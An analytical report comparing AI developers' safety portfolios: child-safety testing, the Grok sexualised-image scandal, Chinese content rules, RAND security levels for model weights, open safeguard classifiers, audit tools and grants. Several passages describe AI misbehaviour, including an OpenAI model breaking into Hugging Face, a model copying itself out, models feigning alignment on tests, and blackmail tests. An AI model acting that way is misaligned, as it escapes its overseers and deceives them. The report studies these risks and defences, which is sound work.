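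OpenAI now tests its models for these problems before release. A test with one question and one answer would miss the failure alleged in the Raine case, where the conversations went on for months. OpenAI therefore also uses simulated conversations, in which an AI system plays a user in distress over many turns and may push the model towards a harmful answer. Graders then check the replies against a policy written with clinicians. One test covers self-harm, and another covers emotional reliance, in which a model encourages someone to depend on it at the expense of other people. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable answers from 77% to 91% in difficult conversations about suicide, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Simulated users are inexpensive to run and can be as persistent as real ones, but the test's value depends on how closely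 they resemble real teenagers in distress.

Some of this work was not a response to lawsuits. OpenAI published research with MIT on emotional use of ChatGPT in March 2025, five months before the Raine suit. In April, after users complained, it withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering. The research was planned, but most of the protections came after public failures. Courts have not yet tested the allegations in the suits.

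OpenAI began publishing reports on malicious use in February 2024, without a comparable scandal. By October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks, including scams and covert political campaigns. These reports are more useful as case studies than as statistics, for the same reason that Meta's removals are hard to interpret.

### Google and Anthropic

Like Meta, Google moderates a large platform, YouTube. Its distinctive work on AI content is watermarking, which the Future of Life Institute lists among Google DeepMind's strengths. Google introduced its SynthID watermark in 2023 and had applied it to more than 20 billion items by November 2025.

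SynthID watermarks text by slightly altering how the model chooses its words. When several next words are plausible, it uses a secret key to favour some of them. No single choice looks odd, but over a long passage the favoured words appear more often than chance would produce, and software with the key can detect the pattern. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and short or purely factual answers leave few choices to alter. A picture without a SynthID mark may still be AI-generated, because not every developer uses SynthID.

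Besides this planned work, Google has had to react to failures. In February 2024, it stopped Gemini from generating images of people after the model produced historical scenes with errors such as racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Families have also sued Google, alleging that its chatbot encouraged or affirmed a user's self-harm.

Anthropic is less exposed to most of these harms. It sells mainly to businesses and requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. In a June 2025 study, it found that people sought emotional support or personal advice in only 2.9% of conversations. Its safeguards team and threat reports deal with everyday abuse, such as fraud, as well as severe misuse.

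Anthropic tests how its models handle conversations about self-harm. In December 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of difficult conversations with several turns, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. It also described a classifier that shows users a helpline when a conversation suggests they may be at risk. No scandal at Anthropic prompted this work, though the lawsuits against its rivals were well known by then. Anthropic received the highest grade for current harms, a B-, even though reviewers criticised its military work. The grade doesn't show that Anthropic puts more effort into protecting young people than OpenAI, which received a C, because Anthropic has few teenage users and so fewer chances to fail them.

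### The Grok image scandal

xAI's experience shows what can happen when a company connects an image generator to a social network with few restrictions. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the person in the photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised ones in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

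The Grok feature made an old kind of abuse much easier. Someone who wanted such an image could now get it with a one-line request on a mainstream social network, instead of having to find one of the apps whose ads Meta removes.

xAI reacted in stages. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which left the abuse possible for anyone willing to pay. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The European Commission began its own investigation later that month. The restrictions were incomplete: when Reuters reporters tried the tool soon afterwards with photographs of themselves and colleagues, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55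 prompts, even though they often told it that the person had not agreed.

xAI could have foreseen this. It had launched a "spicy" setting for sexual imagery in August 2025, and journalists quickly used it to make fake nudes of celebrities. At the time, the company already had a filter for questions about biological and chemical weapons. A developer can therefore take precautions against a rare catastrophe and neglect a harm that its own product makes easy. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for current harms, the same grade as Mistral.

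### What Chinese rules require

For Chinese developers, content work is mostly a legal requirement. China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion of the state, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene. If a provider finds illegal output, it must stop it, correct the model and inform the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms.

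A technical standard from February 2024 turns these duties into tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content contrary to core socialist values
- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as theft of trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy
- unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine

China's standard for generative AI requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Each assessment draws 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions in a set it should refuse, and no more than 5% in a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and culture, so a developer can't comply by making its model refuse every political question. Developers may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal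 or harmful. Since September 2025, providers in China have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

These rules favour work that improves test results, such as filtering data, writing question banks and building classifiers. Alibaba divides this work between its Qwen team and its security team, an arrangement the Future of Life Institute counts in the company's favour. DeepSeek's online service checks conversations against a list of risky keywords and has a language model review the matches, according to the company's 2025 paper on its R1 model. Z.ai's Safety Center does similar work on classifiers and jailbreak prevention.

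Many of China's content rules, including those on obscenity, discrimination and privacy, would count as trust and safety anywhere. The political rules protect the state from criticism rather than users from harm, and a developer's total spending on "content safety" would cover both kinds. In December 2025 the Chinese internet regulator also proposed that chatbots imitating human companions must hand over to a person when a user mentions suicide. A Chinese company that adopts this protection will probably be acting on the regulator's view of the danger, whether or not its own staff share it.

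## Protecting model weights and company systems

Security counts as safety work because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the classifiers, account bans and age checks on the developer's systems. The stolen model would still tend to refuse harmful requests, because it learned to do so in training, but the thief could remove that tendency with further training.

Stealing the weights also spares an attacker most of the cost of a frontier model. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The attacker would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but RAND thinks someone might work this out from the weights.

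### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including cracked passwords, bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could use each one. They proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
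|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, limits on who can open sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and off laptops, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
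| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most | A completely separate network, eight layers |

A company can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. Excellent network security achieves little if a researcher keeps a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine.

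The limit on outgoing data relies on the size of frontier models. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy them in under six hours. If the hardware let out only 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft would take about 230 days, giving the company much more time to notice. But a popular chatbot has to send a lot of text to its users. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

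The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed most about the highest. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of requirements for AI data centres at that level.

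### Google DeepMind's level for each danger

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to the capability thresholds in its safety framework. These are the levels in the April 2026 version.

| Threshold | Level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could do great damage, but the groups that would gain most from the model are unlikely to be good at stealing it |
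| Cyberattack | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model, but defenders could adapt |
| Manipulation | 2+ | The harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| AI research: substantially faster progress | 3 | A thief could go on to build more dangerous models, although the weights are only part of what speeds up research |
| AI research: full automation of any team's work | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more capable models |

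Google created Level 2+ by extending RAND's SL2, which does not cover insiders. It adds measures against insiders and against well-resourced outsiders who don't work for a state. These measures include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and staff who can respond to an incident at any hour. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Level 2+ raised the company's standard for misuse risks.

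These recommendations show Google DeepMind's priorities more clearly than a list of dangers does, because stronger security slows research and the company has to decide when the delay is worthwhile. It accepts the most delay for automated AI research, and less for biological weapons. Its argument about weapons has a gap, because the group that steals a model need not be the group that uses it. Skilled thieves could sell the weights or publish them.

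Google also allows itself to accept a lower security level if that level at least matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It argues that the recommendations will have limited value unless the whole field follows them. For example, suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If one company made theft impossible, the chance would fall only to about 19%. But every company could use this argument as an excuse to wait for the others, as with pledges to pause.

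Gemini 3.1 Pro was below all these thresholds, so the framework required none of these security levels for it. The company says its actual security may often exceed them.

### What the other developers promise and report

Anthropic recommends stronger security than Google DeepMind does for some biological risks. It recommends that the industry protect a model at roughly SL4 if the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. Its concern is a well-funded team that might be able to both steal the weights and use them. It makes a similar recommendation for models that automate AI research. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 on its own, but it has firm plans to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, improve many smaller defences and complete research projects on stronger security.

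In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3. Employees would need a colleague's approval and a physical security key to reach the weights, and their access would be temporary. The company would also monitor who used that access, search its premises for listening devices and set traps for intruders.

Anthropic has since built prototype research systems to measure how much productivity it would lose under extreme security, including isolation from outside networks (*Previous goals*, 2026). The company did not put comparable effort into physical security. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

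Another of these projects is meant to detect tampering with Claude's weights. An attacker who secretly altered them could sabotage Anthropic's work or make the model serve the attacker's aims. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. It also began adding digital signatures to all its internal model output, and this has revealed one rare and harmless fault.

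OpenAI's 2025 framework requires security controls when a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists only these controls for a High rating in self-improvement, whereas a High rating in either of the other two areas also requires safeguards against misuse. This suggests that OpenAI considered theft the main danger from a model rated High for self-improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra and said it was strengthening the encryption and protection of its weights.

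OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The framework describes the company's wider security programme in terms of general business standards. OpenAI says it follows ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and undergoes SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which outside auditors check whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. It also says it encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and can require several people to approve access.

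Meta and xAI have made shorter commitments. In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to restrict access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and to prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta could use the commercial condition to justify many gaps in its security. xAI said in August 2025 that its security was enough to stop a motivated attacker who did not work for a state. That would be close to SL3, but xAI gave outsiders little evidence with which to check the claim.

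The companies pay outsiders who report ordinary software flaws, as well as those who report jailbreaks. OpenAI raised its top reward for such flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. It said at the time that its cybersecurity grants had funded 28 outside research projects since 2023. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta for bounties that cover some catastrophic risks. Bounties are good for finding flaws in publicly accessible products, but they don't test whether an employee would accept a bribe.

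### Protection against insiders

Insiders are hard to stop because they need some access to do their jobs. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to a few dozen at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. Better software can help by letting researchers experiment on a model without being able to copy it.

In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's scope. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic may still have defences against these insiders, but the standard no longer required it to show that those defences would work.

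Anthropic recommends much stricter controls for automated AI research, ones that even a company's chief executive could not get around. It is concerned about misuse as well as theft, because employees may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products. Google considers background checks and access limits sufficient against employees who might misuse a model at its current thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

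Some of these defences also guard against the AI systems themselves. Google points out that protecting weights from thieves also helps to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. Anthropic's planned records of AI development have a similar double use. A budget that separated security from alignment would have to put this work in one category or split it arbitrarily.

### Established companies and newer laboratories

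Google was protecting email, payments and cloud customers long before it had a frontier model. In 2024, it paid outside researchers nearly $12 million for reporting security flaws. Gemini benefits from the same security infrastructure, most of whose cost would not appear in an AI safety budget.

Equal spending can therefore buy different things. Suppose Google and a new laboratory each spend an extra $100 million on protecting their models. The laboratory may need much of it for secure logins, managed laptops and an overnight security team. Google already has these, so it can spend the money on problems specific to AI. A laboratory that spends more than Google on AI security might still be less secure, and its higher spending would not show that it was more worried about theft. But a large company also has more employees and connected systems for an attacker to exploit.

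A company's security spending can also rise because its operations change. A developer that rents computing power relies on the cloud provider for guards and locked buildings. Anthropic added goals for securing its data centres and computing platforms in October 2026 because it was building more data centres of its own. It may also have become more worried about attackers, but it would have needed the new work anyway.

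Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download them, so it no longer has a reason to guard copies of that model. Developers such as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have therefore had less reason than Anthropic to spend money on guarding weights. They still need to protect customer data, source code and models they haven't released or tested yet, and to make sure nobody tampers with the files people download.

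Security also protects research methods. A later RAND report covers "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind progress in AI. These are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An open-weight developer may want to keep its training methods secret even though it releases the resulting weights.

### Security incidents in 2025 and 2026

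Companies have confirmed several incidents that involved weaknesses other than poor protection of weights. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without permission, bypassing the usual review. It promised round-the-clock monitoring and new checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review. Requiring a second person's approval is one of the simplest protections against insiders, and xAI had not enforced it on a product with millions of users.

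In November 2025, OpenAI reported that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, an analytics company OpenAI used, and taken the names and email addresses of some business customers. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published source code for its programming tool Claude Code and blamed human error. Neither incident exposed model weights, but both show that suppliers and routine software releases can be weak points even when a company guards its most valuable files well.

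Despite its size, Google was vulnerable to theft by an employee. In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former engineer of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and supercomputers. The thefts took place in 2022 and 2023, so they are poor evidence of how secure Google is now.

The Hugging Face break-in was different because the attacker was OpenAI's own model. OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every use of models with tools. It then separated risky work more strictly from the internet, so that a single failure should not let a model out. In the new monitoring system, simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful investigators.

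OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even if everyone follows this procedure, a model could continue for about an hour after detection, which is a long time for a system that can carry out an attack on its own.

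Incident counts are a poor way to compare these companies. OpenAI's discovery of an alleged spy, for example, could reflect good detection or poor vetting. A company with no reported incidents may have strong defences, or it may not have noticed the attackers. RAND warns that most advanced intrusions go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public.

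### What outsiders can check

Security is the least visible part of a safety portfolio, partly because describing a weakness may help someone exploit it. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap for this reason, but all its full-time employees can read the full version. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker had to estimate how secure AI companies were because this was "not publicly stated anywhere".

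An outsider can check what a company has promised and whether it later weakened the promise, as Anthropic did with its promise about insiders. Customers can ask for audit reports, and researchers can read the rules of a bounty programme. These sources show that a company has certain controls, but not whether the controls would stop a foreign intelligence agency. Google adopts the goals of RAND's security levels but not RAND's lists of specific measures, so nobody can use those lists to confirm that Google has reached level 3.

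Independent reviewers with private access could learn more. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover its security measures, and it plans to let outside reviewers read versions with few or no redactions and comment publicly on whether the removed material matters. It requires such a review if a report omits important information and covers a model that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can also request a review, which may stay private. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its defences would work.

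Laws could require companies to disclose successful thefts. California's SB 53 treats the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. In its June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic recommended a broader definition that would include any unauthorised removal of the weights, even if it had not yet led to harm.

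## Safety models, tools and grants given to others

Developers keep control of their best models but give away some of the related safety work. Several publish classifiers and research software for anyone to use, and some fund outside researchers. These contributions are easier to compare across companies than most safety work, because a company has to publish a tool or announce a grant before outsiders can benefit from it.

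### Open safeguard models

Meta released Llama Guard in 2023 so that chatbot developers could check prompts and answers with a ready-made classifier. Other companies have since released the weights of similar models. The table draws on *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tested many of them, and on OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

| Developer | Model | Year | Billions of weights | Source of the rules |
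|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 | Fixed list |
| Google | ShieldGemma | 2024 | 2 or 9 | Fixed list |
| NVIDIA | NemotronGuard | 2025 | 8 | Fixed list |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 | Fixed list |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 21 or 117 | The deployer's own policy |

IBM's Granite Guardian also works mainly from a fixed list. The first Llama Guard was trained on about 14,000 examples, and Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million. The newest model that *TRACE* lists, YuFeng-XGuard from 2026, was trained on 2.8 million and explains its judgements. It builds on Alibaba's Qwen3, and NVIDIA's model builds on Meta's Llama 3.1, so open-weight models have become a base for other people's safeguards.

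Meta also publishes defences for AI agents. Its Prompt Guard 2 is a very small model that looks for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. LlamaFirewall combines Prompt Guard 2 with a check on the agent's reasoning and a scanner for insecure code. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a rival product, lists both Meta tools as English-only and Qwen3Guard as multilingual.

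### Fixed lists and written policies

Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard are designed differently. Meta chose a list of forbidden categories, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation, and trained Llama Guard to recognise them. The model labels each message as safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, gives the category. A deployer gets some protection immediately, but may have to retrain the model to enforce a very different set of rules.

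OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that whoever deploys gpt-oss-safeguard supplies the categories, definitions and thresholds in a written policy. Mozilla.ai offers the model in its own toolkit, and its page *gpt-oss-safeguard* says that the policy becomes the model's standing instructions. The model then reasons about the text being judged and ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". A gaming forum could define cheating in a paragraph, see which posts the model flags, and rewrite the paragraph the same afternoon.

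Qwen3Guard makes a fixed list somewhat more flexible by adding a middle label, "Controversial". A strict deployer can treat messages with this label as unsafe, as *PGuard* (2026) did when it compared Qwen3Guard with other safeguards.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow a written policy, using 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model had to name every rule the conversation broke.

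The easiest policies have about 16 rules that a model can judge separately. The next level adds exceptions and conditions. In one example, a chatbot must make clear that its guidance on using someone's social media posts is not legal advice. An exception waives this rule for a user under deadline pressure, but then requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. The hardest policies express such rules through invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it has already learned about safety.

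| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whole policy at once | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

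These percentages count only perfect answers. A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 94% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 16 right in about 37% of cases (0.94¹⁶). A tool that scores 38.6% could therefore still be useful.

The strict scoring does not fully explain the poor results on harder policies. Zhang and colleagues also calculated how often the model and the answer key disagreed about rules that at least one of them marked as broken. For the larger safeguard model, the disagreement rate was 18% on the easiest policies, 52% on those with exceptions and 68% on the hardest.

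Giving the model one rule at a time, along with the parts of the policy that affect that rule, solved much of the problem with exceptions. But this takes about 29 runs per conversation instead of one, and someone has to work out beforehand which rules affect each other.

GPT-5.5 was better at reading whole policies, but it refused to judge 7.9% of the cases, compared with 0.5% for the larger safeguard model. The scores exclude refusals. Refusals are a weakness in moderation because the material a model refuses to read may be what most needs checking.

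Most of the researchers work at ByteDance, whose own model ranked in the middle of the general-purpose models tested. They did not test fixed-list safeguards, which are not designed to read a new policy, so their results can't show whether Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard would stop more harm in an ordinary chatbot.

A deployer may not need a specialised safeguard model. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested how well models moderate several kinds of media. The best general-purpose model scored 91.9 overall and the best specialised one 86.0. But the general-purpose model has 311 billion weights, compared with 7 billion for the specialised one, so using it to check every message would cost far more. The benchmark also measures usefulness and reliability, because a safeguard can get a high safety score by flagging almost everything.

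### Tools for studying models

Anthropic's main research tools cover the same fields as its papers. In October 2025 it released Petri, a program for auditing a model's behaviour. A researcher describes a situation to explore, and an AI auditor plays the user, invents the setting and talks with the model over many turns. Another AI system scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Bloom, released two months later, generates many scenarios to measure how often a model shows a single behaviour that the researcher names.

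Anthropic also published software that traces some of the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. Researchers can change the strength of a feature inside the network and see whether the output changes as they expected. According to Anthropic, both this software and Petri came out of its fellowship programme for outside researchers.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, also for interpretability, is a collection of sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down a model's internal activity into features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The first version, from 2024, covers Gemma 2, and the second, from December 2025, covers Gemma 3. Training these networks takes a lot of computing power, so the release gives university groups autoencoders they might not be able to afford to train themselves. It covers only the Gemma models, since outsiders can't access Gemini's internal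 activity.

In December 2025, OpenAI published a set of tests for chain-of-thought monitorability. In one kind of test, researchers change something in the prompt that affects the model's answer, then check whether a monitor reading the model's reasoning can identify what changed the answer.

Most of the technical teams OpenAI named for the AI Safety Index work on alignment or interpretability, but two of the tools it has released, gpt-oss-safeguard and a classifier for abusive images, are for trust and safety. Anthropic puts a great deal of work into misuse classifiers but keeps them private, while it shares its tools for auditing and interpretability. Google has released both kinds of tool.

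The safety tools Meta has released fit the common claim about the company better than its safety report on Muse Spark does. Llama Guard filters forbidden content, and Meta's CyberSecEval benchmarks test whether models write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. But Meta was also releasing the Llama models, whose users needed their own filter.

### Grants and fellowships

In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research. That was about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as backers. More than 800 applicants competed for the first 60 grants. One funded project uses the economics of incentives to design rules for AI systems, and another tries to make the results of training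 easier to predict.

The research is deliberately unlike most of OpenAI's own. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that developers are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theories that may matter if today's methods stop working. OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects receive money. The grant is therefore a hedge against OpenAI's own approach being wrong, though it is small for a company of that size.

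The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, has promised far more, but it hasn't said how much will go to safety. Its $25 billion commitment covers both curing diseases and "AI resilience". Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, reported in March that the first billion would come within a year. That sum also covers jobs and community programmes. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, listed the initial subjects for resilience as the effects of AI on children, defences against biological threats, and the safety of AI models. Only the last clearly includes alignment research. In September the Foundation announced more than $125 million for health data, according to Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*. The $25 billion includes health spending of this kind, so the whole sum can't be counted as safety spending.

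OpenAI has also begun to fund research on AI and child safety. In November it committed $2 million to a network whose members control their own conclusions and can publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*.

Anthropic's largest known programme supports people rather than projects. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, each for four months. Anthropic offered its 2026 fellows $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing power, or roughly $125,000 each over 17 weeks ($65,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing power). Two hundred fellowships on these terms would cost about $25 million, though earlier fellows may have had different terms and some may not have spent the full amount.

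The Anthropic fellowships are less independent than the Alignment Project's grants. Anthropic's researchers propose projects that follow the company's priorities, and fellows choose among them. Over 35% of past fellows then joined Anthropic full-time, so the programme is partly a way to recruit. It has still produced much that others can use. Over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship, and one project tested 16 leading models from several companies for harmful behaviour such as blackmail. An earlier fellow's method for blocking new jailbreaks became part of Anthropic's own ASL-3 safeguards.

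OpenAI started its own fellowship in September 2026, covering subjects from ethics and privacy to the oversight of AI agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that the company announced it in April, hours after the New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams. OpenAI had presumably begun planning the fellowship before that report, but paying outside fellows for five months doesn't replace a permanent team.

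Google DeepMind's support is harder to measure. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with a research fund worth $5 million to $15 million a year, but the source is a third-party website that lists grants. Granted AI, another listing service, removed a fund with almost the same name because it could not confirm the fund with an official source. The figure is too uncertain to use in a comparison.

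Google does confirm a smaller commitment. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint call for proposals worth up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA. The announcement does not break down the sum by funder. Individual grants can reach $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The grants fund research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents from different organisations trade and negotiate with each other, which fits DeepMind's long-standing interest in game theory.

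Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also support a joint fund of more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund's recipients include Apollo Research, for work on detecting scheming by AI agents. Apollo is also an outside evaluator of OpenAI's models, so some of its money comes, through the fund, from the industry it examines.

### Meta, xAI and access to models

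The Summer 2026 Index found no mentorship programme and no dedicated grants for outside safety research at Meta, xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese developers. The indicator covers AI safety research, so it would miss any grants Meta gives for other subjects, such as online abuse. Meta is rich enough that lack of money doesn't explain the gap there. Thinking Machines Lab, a much younger developer, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

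Releasing a model's weights also supports outside researchers. They can download the model, examine its internal activity, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later. DeepSeek also releases versions saved partway through training, which let researchers study how a behaviour develops. Anthropic and OpenAI usually give outside researchers up to $1,000 in credits to use their models, and reserve deeper access for a few testing partners. Even Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open models and publicly available services, so some of the research Anthropic funds depends on models released by its less safety-minded competitors.

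OpenAI's embedded assessors now include Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems, as well as METR and Apollo, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Help for deployers or a transfer of responsibility

Open safeguard models help some people. A small company could not easily collect over a million labelled examples, but it can download Qwen3Guard, whose smallest version runs on modest hardware. OpenAI's larger model fits on a single high-end chip. Researchers can also test these models without permission, as Zhang and colleagues did, whereas they can only probe Anthropic's private classifiers from outside. *PGuard* still used Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard for comparison in November 2026. This is evidence that researchers use them, but it doesn't show how many products rely on them.

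The opposing argument is that these releases leave the hard decisions to whoever deploys a model. OpenAI provides no default policy with gpt-oss-safeguard, so *AprielGuard* (2025) had to supply one to test the model. OpenAI calls the release a research preview and does not run the model for customers. The deployer has to write the rules, provide the hardware, check the results and deal with the mistakes. Start-ups without trust and safety staff need the most help and may be the least able to write a good policy. OpenAI wrote its guide with ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools, which should make writing a policy easier. But *SafePyramid* suggests that even a carefully written policy can fail once it has many exceptions.

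Whether this division of labour is fair depends on the danger. A gaming forum knows better than OpenAI what counts as cheating, so it should write that rule itself. But it probably doesn't know which questions about pathogens are dangerous, and a developer with biosecurity specialists can't reasonably expect it to find out.

The objection is strongest when a company releases a capable model's weights and offers a separate classifier as protection. Honest deployers will install the classifier, which may prevent many accidents, but someone who wants help with an attack will leave it out.

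## Whether threat models explain the different mixes

Outsiders often treat a company's safety portfolio as a guide to its beliefs about danger. With Anthropic as the example, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A company that expects a certain danger will work to prevent it.
2. Anthropic does a lot of work on models that might deceive their developers.
3. So Anthropic expects such deception to be a serious danger.

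The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because Anthropic could do the same work for another reason. But the argument can make it probable if companies mostly choose their safety work by threat model. The best evidence that they do is in their strategy documents.

### How the companies explain their choices

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) links specific fears to projects. Anthropic worried that a model might learn to "play along" with safety tests. A model that passed every test could be either safe or deceptive, and Anthropic thought interpretability had the best chance of telling the two apart. It also worried that people would be unable to judge the work of models more capable than themselves, so it studied ways for AI systems to help them do so. It planned to train small, harmless models to be deceptive so it could study deception before it appeared in a powerful model.

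Anthropic based this programme on three scenarios that differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, rather than on a single prediction.

| Scenario | What turns out to be true | Anthropic's planned role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely enough, and the main risks are misuse, toxic output and social upheaval | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers with the upheaval |
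| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough research can prevent it | Find safe training methods and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control systems much more capable than people | Collect the evidence and warn the world not to build them |

Anthropic called this a "portfolio approach" and aimed it mainly at the intermediate scenarios, because it thought research would make the most difference there. A company's safety work is therefore weaker evidence of which scenario it considers most likely, since it may focus on the one where its work would matter most.

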